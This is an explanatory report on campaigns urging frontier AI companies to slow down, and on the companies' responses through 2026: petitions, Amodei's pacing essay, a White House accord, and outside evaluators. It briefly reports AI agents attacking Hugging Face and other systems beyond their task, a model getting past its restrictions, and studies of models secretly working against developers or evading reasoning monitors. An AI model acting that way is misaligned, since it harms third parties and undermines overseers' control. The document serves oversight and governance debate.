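
Some groups want frontier development to halt, while others ask for testing or transparency. Sociologists call the influence of more extreme groups on moderates' prospects the "radical flank effect". It can help moderates because a company may make a deal with them to protect itself from a radical group, or because a demand for a total halt may make a modest request sound reasonable. It can also hurt them if the public or politicians come to associate everyone who worries about AI with the movement's most extreme members.

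*Extending Nonmarket Strategy* tests the first of these possibilities with a model and an online experiment about internet privacy. Each participant played one of four roles: two advertising technology companies, a cooperative campaign group and a confrontational one. The cooperative group could endorse and work with only one company. The confrontational group then attacked the other with a hacking campaign, which cost that company as much advertising revenue as the group had threatened. Both companies therefore offered to strengthen privacy protection in return for the cooperative group's help.

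The companies offered more when the threatened harm was greater. Participants who controlled the cooperative group's money gave some of it to the confrontational group, apparently because they saw that a stronger threat would improve their own bargaining position. Both groups favoured the company that already had a basic privacy policy. It offered less than its rival but was more likely to win the partnership, which gives companies a reason to regulate themselves before anyone targets them.

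The experiment supports the idea that a credible threat helps moderates bargain, but its rules guaranteed that the threat would succeed. A small group that demands a halt to AI development but can't harm a developer would not have the same effect. The game also had no voters or journalists who might turn against both groups, so it didn't test whether radical demands discredit moderate ones. Participants' attitudes towards the other players had little influence on their choices, so the experiment gives at most weak support to the idea that an extreme demand makes a modest one more appealing.

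Companies and donors can often tell moderate groups from radical ones. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* cites a survey of businesses by the news site GreenBiz, which classed the Environmental Defense Fund as a "Trusted Partner" and RAN as one of "The Uninvited". According to Baron and Diermeier, some donors who dislike confrontation give to the Nature Conservancy but not to RAN or Greenpeace. A radical group is less likely to damage moderates when people can tell them apart. That may be difficult in AI, because "pacing", "pausing" and "stopping" sound alike to someone new to the debate.

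## How have AI companies answered public calls to slow down?

Since 2023, campaigners have asked frontier developers for a pause, a halt, a ban and a slower pace. The companies mostly ignored or declined these requests until the summer of 2026. By mid-September, the heads of several companies were calling for a slower pace themselves. Campaigners can claim some credit for that change, but it is hard to say how much, because AI models also broke into outside companies' systems that summer.

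### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for a government moratorium if companies did not agree quickly. The pause would not apply to other research or to products already on sale. The institute's staff wrote the letter with advice from deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. More than 30,000 people signed. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to sign.

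The Future of Life Institute guessed in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that AI companies would like to pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on. A public commitment by all of them would remove that pressure, but this would work only if the companies did want to pause.

Sam Altman responded to the letter in April at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saying it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time". Altman rejected the letter even though OpenAI was doing roughly what it asked, at least for the moment. But he promised no minimum wait and did not say that the letter had influenced the company's plans.

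One of Altman's objections was that the letter left out safety issues raised by other things OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). This was a good objection, because a limit on training bigger models does not stop a company from connecting an existing one to new tools.

Executives were much more willing to sign a statement that did not require them to do anything. On May 30, 2023, Altman, Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, joined hundreds of experts in declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that the 22-word text dropped the "contentious pause business."

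### Hunger strikes and a proposed ban

Protesters calling for a halt demonstrated outside the companies' offices in 2025. In June, PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office over missing safety information for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In September, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began one outside Google DeepMind's. Trazzi wanted Hassabis to say publicly that his company would stop developing frontier models if the other leading developers did too.

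Neither company stopped. But Trazzi's demand would have required very little of Google DeepMind, since a promise to pause if rivals do has no effect while they carry on. Hassabis came close to making that promise four months later, when an interviewer at Davos asked him about a joint pause. The strikers may have helped prompt interviewers to ask about this, but there is no evidence that they changed his mind.

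In October 2025 a new statement from the Future of Life Institute went much further. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The heads of the frontier developers did not sign. Some of them would have been calling for a ban on their own stated goal. According to TheWrap, Mark Zuckerberg talks every quarter about reaching superintelligence.

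### The employees' petition

"Pacing the Frontier", the statement of July 28, 2026, came from people inside AI companies, with support from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI (CNA). It warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. It called for "technical and governance tools" for slowing down, but did not specify the tools or say when anyone should use them.

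The petition had 1,134 signatures by the end of the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,324 by early August, Willison reports. A count quoted by thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, compares the early signatures with the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
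|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These shares are small, but the staff totals include people who do not build models, and a larger share of senior researchers signed. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but no SpaceXAI staff.

Both leading companies replied on social media. Anthropic said it supported the petition and pointed to its own research on AI systems that help to build their successors. OpenAI was more guarded, saying that AI development might "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman did not sign the petition, but in an interview released the same day he said that developers might have to slow down voluntarily.

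Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, called the petition "softpedaling". He objected to its opening line, which says that AI could create a better future but is not guaranteed to. He argued that officials would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was small or very large. Thezvi conceded that the line was weak but thought its vagueness was deliberate and worthwhile, because it let people who disagreed about the size of the danger all sign.

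The petition was also easy for employers to accept because its wording required nothing of them. Nearly half of the early signatures came from staff at a company whose chief executive had also signed. To that extent, the industry was lobbying the government more than staff were putting pressure on the industry. Some signatories went further in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that no company was willing to leave alone, and a colleague, Micah Carroll, thought that an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban might soon become urgent.

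### Jacob Coxon resigns

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years on pre-training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives toned this down in public. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

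Coxon criticised both companies. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he considered a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities a possible answer.

In an interview summarised in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he feared that it would have to as the race grew more intense. He had worked there for only four months, so his account is better evidence of what his colleagues believed than of how the company behaves under pressure. He left two months before any of his shares would have vested, which is some evidence that he was sincere.

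Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately comment, but some of their staff did. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, made it difficult to dismiss Coxon as one disgruntled employee by writing that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026), he then clarified that he considered the risk from present models low and was worried about what they might lead to.

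### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Four days later Dario Amodei published his essay. Earlier in 2026 he had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", arguing that authoritarian countries would carry on. He now gave two reasons for slowing down anyway.

The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building the next generation. He wrote that this had drastically sped up progress at Anthropic and across the industry since about the summer, and that it could outpace people's ability to control the results.

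The other was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. The damage was small, but Amodei thought a more capable swarm with the same faults could be catastrophic. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic and others had experienced similar but less severe incidents, so he wanted every developer to act as if its own agents had carried out the attack.

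He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** They check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Banks already host supervisors in a similar way. Besides committing Anthropic to this step, Amodei asked governments to require it of the other developers.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
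- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

According to the Los Angeles Times, Amodei ranked possible global agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Next would be an agreement to test models before release. After that would come a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he compared to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. A general slowdown or pause would be hardest.

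He also set a limit on how much democracies could slow down by themselves. If American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, he wrote, Chinese projects would overtake them. The plan therefore allows a long slowdown only if the lead is long or China joins in.

Amodei still thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have had little use for the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn a lot from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

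This is a strong argument about alignment research, but the 2023 letter had another purpose. The Future of Life Institute wanted companies to use the pause to coordinate and governments to start overseeing very capable models and the computing power behind them. That work could have begun without a deceptive model. Amodei himself says that more time would help the public deliberate, which was as true in 2023 as in 2026. He could fairly reply that six months would have been too short to set up such institutions, and the Future of Life Institute also admitted that this would take longer.

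### Nine hours of agreement

Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a Saturday. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists the responses. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Musk's support surprised many people because SpaceXAI had stayed out of the industry's recent calls for a slowdown, though he had signed the 2023 letter.

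Only Altman matched a specific commitment, promising to host embedded evaluators too. Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay without saying what their own companies would do.

Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, responded that the company was rapidly increasing the share of its work devoted to alignment, and that alignment could become "the gating factor for scaling" as Meta got closer to the frontier, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*. That leaves Meta free to continue at full speed until it catches up.

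Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, was one of the few executives to object. He argued that a handful of powerful companies in one country would be setting limits for everyone, protected by a waiver from competition law. Cohere is a smaller competitor that such rules might hurt, but he could still be right about who would write them.

### David Sacks says "go ahead"

David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI czar until March, replied that night. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces most of his post. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, so they could slow it down whenever they liked, and that he supported them if their unreleased models were frightening enough. But he said they should stop "pretending" that they needed anyone's permission, a suspension of antitrust law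 or a government approval process. If they did not slow down, he argued, people would know that the essay was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

Sacks also thought slowing down was good business. A company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack could face enormous liability, and customers want models that behave predictably.

Sacks was right that each company could slow down alone, and Altman agreed that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. But Sacks called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly, while another White House official counted at least five frontier developers. If the official was right, the two companies could slow down together and still lose their lead to Google. Sacks also told them that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to "agree not to build it", but he refused the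 antitrust waiver that might make such an agreement legal.

Liability may also do least to prevent the most dangerous failures, because it gives a company a reason to avoid damage it could be made to pay for, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any developer could pay. It may work better for ordinary failures, and Europe is about to rely on it more. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that from December 9, 2026, EU law treats standalone software as a product under strict liability.

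Sacks did not seem to share the companies' fears. Two days after the essay, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) quoted him saying the alarm was "becoming a panic". His challenge made it politically easier for the companies to slow down, but it did not help them if a rival refused to.

### Why September?

Some observers suspected the executives had other reasons for speaking up. Anthropic was preparing to go public and hoped investors would value it at $2 trillion. The analyst Carolina Milanesi told TheWrap that a company with a reputation for safety "has to say something". The site added that a slower pace would lower investors' expectations of how fast Anthropic had to move.

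Berkowitz emphasised the companies' fear of regulation. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress wanted to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing to ban superintelligence and force a pause. By limiting themselves, the companies might avoid a government crackdown whose terms they didn't choose.

Altman's behaviour fits the stock-market explanation less well. In an interview released on the day of the essay, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale. Delaying meant that OpenAI and its staff would wait longer for a great deal of money, although it could also spare the company from selling shares while investors were worried about its models.

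Anthropic's concern also began before Coxon's posts and the autumn campaign. It published its research on recursive self-improvement in June, and Amodei signed the petition in July. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. None of this rules out commercial motives, because Anthropic sells its products partly on its reputation for safety. An executive could have published the same essay out of sincere concern or calculation, so the companies' later actions are better evidence of their motives.

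### Dissent inside OpenAI

In May 2024, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concern about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI. Two had reportedly been fired for allegedly leaking information. Jan Leike, who resigned as co-leader of a team working on controlling superintelligence, said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The company then closed the team and spread its work across other groups.

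In the first days of October 2026, OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had played a key role in investigating the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that revealed its scale. Their accounts appear in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak said a manager attributed his firing to how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

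Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety groups, and he denied leaking the company's secrets. In a letter to the board's safety committee, the three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

OpenAI replied on October 9 that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. It also agreed with the researchers that developers should preserve the ability to monitor their models, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

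Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher who works closely with an evaluator has to share sensitive information, and without exact rules the researcher may share something they consider necessary and the company considers a leak. The three asked for "well-defined internal procedures" for such work, which would protect both sides.

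Whatever the motive, the dismissals can silence other employees, who see only that three people who dealt with outside safety groups lost their jobs. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but this did not happen in the following weeks. METR was one of the four organisations that signed agreements with the company in November.

### Bengio asks researchers to leave

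On the day the three published their letter, Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) addressed "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He admitted that he had once played down the risks because he loved his research. He granted that insiders would lose information and resources by leaving. But he thought that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

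Bengio also complained that the companies' chief executives were not acting as if they believed they had a choice. He was replying to Altman, who had said that the world had one. Altman and Amodei had both addressed the UN Security Council the week before, in speeches that Bengio found very similar to his own.

One risk of Bengio's advice is that the most careful people will leave and less careful ones will make the decisions. Those who leave may also strengthen a competitor. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, as did Leike, who left in 2024 and signed the July petition as an Anthropic employee. Bengio therefore asked people to leave the frontier companies altogether, and suggested joining groups such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI. LawZero needs staff, so he has an interest in people taking this advice, though he was warning about these risks long before he founded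 it.

Resigning worked unusually well for Coxon, who reached more people in one night than most campaigns do in years. The hundredth researcher to resign would probably get less attention, and would influence the company mainly by being hard to replace.

Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, then joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator and public disclosure of companies' AI breaches (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). In November, Bengio repeated his appeal to employees in CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*.

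### Six ways to answer

The companies' replies fall into six types.

| Reply | Example | What the company committed itself to |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Meta and DeepSeek did not answer TheWrap's questions about Amodei's plan | Nothing |
| Agreement in words | Altman and Hassabis signed the 2023 statement on extinction | Nothing specific |
| A conditional yes | Hassabis would advocate a pause if everyone else paused | Nothing until rivals act |
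| Passing the question to governments | OpenAI answered the petition by offering to help with work led by the US government | Help with a process that did not yet exist |
| A unilateral step | Anthropic promised to host embedded evaluators | Access for outsiders, whatever rivals do |
| Action against critics | OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, though it denies that their criticism was the reason | Nothing |

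One reply can combine several types of response. Amodei's essay contained a unilateral step, a conditional yes and a request to governments. The unilateral step concerned inspection, which demands less of a company than limiting its speed. The limits on speed depended on rivals, governments or China. Altman's reply followed the same pattern.

AI companies became less likely to openly refuse calls to slow down. In 2023, Altman could criticise the pause letter with few consequences. By September 2026, the leading developers found it easier to agree that AI should slow down and argue about the conditions than to refuse outright.

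### How much did the campaigns achieve?

The companies did not meet any campaign's main demand. They did not pause for six months in 2023, stop frontier development in 2025 or accept a ban on superintelligence. The July petition asked the government to act, so the companies could not fulfil it alone.

The clearest changes in conduct followed security incidents. OpenAI paused some testing before the employees published their petition, so the petition cannot have caused that pause. Altman told an interviewer that the Hugging Face attack was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", according to The Straits Times. OpenAI paused again in September after another model got past its restrictions. Amodei gave two reasons for pacing, the attack and the speed of AI progress, and did not list a campaign among them.

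Executives may not want to admit that they gave in to pressure, but their statements show signs of the campaigns' influence. Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the petition and linked to its website. He also learned from the petition that senior people at rival companies would support a slowdown, at least in principle. That matters when each company's willingness to be careful depends on what it expects the others to do.

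Coxon's posts probably affected when Amodei published his essay, which came out four days later. The posts had turned a debate among specialists into national news and given members of Congress a reason to act. Amodei had presumably been thinking about the subject for longer, so the posts may have hastened the essay without changing what it said.

Earlier campaigns offer a rough comparison. The 2023 letter drew intense press coverage and tens of thousands of signatures, but campaigners then had no example of a model attacking another company, and the developers carried on. Campaigners in 2026 had one, and within two months two companies had promised to admit outside evaluators. By then, however, the models were also far more capable, the critics included the companies' own staff, and an election was close. Most plausibly, the incidents persuaded executives that something was wrong, while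 the campaigns gave them a proposal to adopt and made silence more embarrassing.

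## What did the pledges of autumn 2026 produce?

Seventeen days after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, he and the leaders of five other companies signed a one-page safety accord with President Trump. By early December, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and OpenAI had signed up four outside assessors, but the two companies disagreed about how to measure a limit on AI's capabilities.

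### The White House accord

The company leaders who signed on September 29 were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to NDTV Profit (2026). They called the document the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and that day he ordered federal agencies to do the same, so the accord covers models that already exist. It has four layers of control:

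- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
- **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses the same controls.
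- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the teams and auditors and see that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. They promised to carry out the controls and audits even if the law did not require them, and added that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Under that wording, every signatory can still oppose any particular bill.

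Large companies check their accounts in a similar way. A finance department keeps the books, internal auditors test them, an outside firm examines them, and a board committee hears about problems. But the outside firm applies accounting standards that the company did not write. NDTV Profit points out that the accord does not specify who will choose the AI auditors or what standards they will apply, and that it sets no penalties. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a weak control was working as the company intended. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that companies could "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

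None of the four layers limits how fast a company may train its models. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei, who had called for a slower pace, and Huang, who did not accept that call, could therefore both sign without changing their positions.

### "Morally binding"

When a reporter asked whether the accord was binding, Trump replied, "I think it's morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. A moral obligation can influence a company if other people find out when the company breaks it. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the effort, and said he would appoint an official to oversee the accord. The committee could put some pressure on companies if it saw the auditors'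 reports, but the accord sends those reports to each company's own board.

Trump defended self-policing by saying that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to get into easily. He added that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could catch people who misused them. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which could act if a company misled consumers about its safety practices. Prosecuting criminals also does little about a model that breaks into another company's systems without being told to, the problem that had alarmed people that summer.

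Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, made a better case for the accord. He told AP that it balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate and improve safety. This is a good reason not to prescribe a particular monitoring method, but a weaker one for letting the audited company decide what counts as passing.

The critics mostly wanted legal duties. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster" (Common Dreams, 2026). Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. The accord does not address the race, because a signatory is no better off if its rivals keep their word than if they break it.

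Some signatories were already doing parts of what they promised. Anthropic and OpenAI had both pledged to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI already had a safety committee on its board. Meta and SpaceXAI, which had made fewer promises of this kind, probably took on more by signing. Some other developers did not sign. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. Both of their companies had signed the White House commitments of 2023.

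The accord did make outside evaluation more acceptable to the government. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that administration officials had distrusted the best-qualified evaluators because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI down. The commitments could also become legally enforceable in California. If a signatory copies the four layers into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, the attorney general can sue it for not following them.

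### What would an employee see?

Amodei's September pledge, which Altman matched, went further than the accord by promising embedded evaluators employee-like access. Evaluators with such access could read internal discussions, ask other teams what went wrong last week, and follow a problem for months, whereas an auditor who receives a fixed set of documents can investigate only the questions that someone thought to ask beforehand.

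OpenAI had already tried a limited version. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each placed one researcher inside the company to study its system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators found flaws in the monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they did not verify the fixes.

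The public learned much less than OpenAI did. The company received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, on October 22. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. Keeping an unrepaired flaw secret protects everyone, but readers who don't know whether a company has removed something can't tell how much to trust the rest.

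On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi, who quotes the terms at length, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. The table compares these projects with the summer pilot and with a review that METR did at Anthropic.

| Project | Length or scope | Access | Independence and publication | Compared with an employee's access |
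|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer | Three weeks; one researcher each | Code, documents and some staff | Public summary only; OpenAI could redact it | Deep, but brief and supervised |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months; six people | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers | Two public reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Substantial, within an agreed scope |
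| METR at OpenAI, first phase | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model saved during training, and records of its behaviour | METR sets its own priorities within the run | Detailed, but limited to one run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, alignment tests and their results, and researchers | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI | Narrow and brief |
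| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The inner workings of models | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers; will also publish what it learns | Closer to a specialist contractor |
| METR at Anthropic, review of the pace of AI progress | Several months | Test scores of unreleased models, other internal data and staff interviews | METR reached its own conclusions; Anthropic redacted much of the evidence | Deep, for one question |

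Apollo's terms are better than the summer's. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers will at least know where the evidence has gaps.

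Apollo will also examine whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions and whether OpenAI would notice, both of which bear directly on loss of control. It will look for evidence in the training process, in tests designed to provoke such behaviour and in records of how staff used the models. If Apollo finds that training rewarded deception, OpenAI will learn something that an ordinary test before release might have missed.

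METR proposed a wide survey of misaligned behaviour, including internal incidents, but OpenAI limited the first phase to one training run. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. It studies what happens inside models, and its main audience is OpenAI's own staff. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests Goodfire values its independence.

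The largest gap is that none of the four assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators largely to do that. OpenAI also limits whom the assessors can talk to and gives them no access to its Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, asked colleagues "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He recalled watching outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access after Altman's public promise.

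OpenAI has a legitimate reason for caution, since an evaluator could take its secrets to a rival. But keeping evaluators' devices on the premises, as the summer pilot did, is one way to reduce that danger without hiding information from them. The company can also restrict what evaluators publish while letting them read widely. If it restricts what they can see, they may never discover that they should have asked about something else.

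OpenAI presented the November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. The agreements may well fulfill the accord, which is easier to keep than the pledge because it requires an outside auditor but does not mention employee-like access.

Anthropic has also started to carry out its pledge, and Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. METR's review of the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, published on November 5, began before the pledge and is separate from it, but it is evidence of how far the company will open its records. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave METR "complete independence" to form its conclusions but conceded that Anthropic had "redacted a lot", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).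 He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

McCandlish's second reason is plausible, but it creates a problem for any inspection scheme, because the evidence that best shows how fast a company is moving may also help its rivals move faster. A government body could read that evidence without publishing it, but companies would then have to trust the government with their secrets.

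Google, Meta and SpaceXAI promised less, committing only to the external auditor that the accord calls for. Zuckerberg called the accord's controls and audits "a significant positive step", but he had also described the accord as only "a start".

### What would a limit on capabilities measure?

Embedded evaluators can check whether a company keeps to a limit only if someone has set one. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to pass certain capability levels until they can better understand and monitor their models. He suggested measuring those levels partly by perplexity.

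Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Suppose it gives the three words that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. To calculate the perplexity, take the inverse of each probability, multiply the results and take the cube root, because there are three words:

(2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 4.

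On average, the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the logarithm of perplexity. If it uses natural logarithms, as is standard in machine learning, a perplexity of 4 is reported as 1.39 and a perplexity of 2 as 0.69. The next table converts OpenAI's figures into the probability that a model typically gives the correct token.

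| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Large changes in ability accompanied these seemingly small differences in score. Pachocki stressed that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more new abilities at the next level and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. This makes it hard to choose a limit. Developers could defend 0.70 as a place to stop and look, but not as the score at which a specific danger begins.

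### OpenAI's proposal of November 30

Altman and Brockman developed the idea eight days later. They wanted limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could raise these limits as safety techniques improved and human abilities grew, but would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would give up on superintelligence rather than let people lose control of the future, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They asked other leading developers to make the same commitment.

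They wrote that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing. Similarly, a patient with an honest, well-meaning doctor may still be unable to judge the treatment. OpenAI would accept some dependence on systems people can't understand, but wants society to decide how much.

The first limit would concern monitoring. Developers now watch for misbehaviour partly by reading models' written reasoning. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman said this may work less well as models do more of their computation without writing it out. Pachocki's example of a milestone was a successor to this method.

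Suppose five developers agreed that none would train a model below 0.70 until a new monitor had caught 99 of 100 planted acts of sabotage in an outside laboratory's test. That would be an if-then commitment like the ones in safety frameworks, except that it would bind all five companies jointly. It would also help with OpenAI's complaint after its September pause that it had stopped without knowing whether rivals took comparable precautions.

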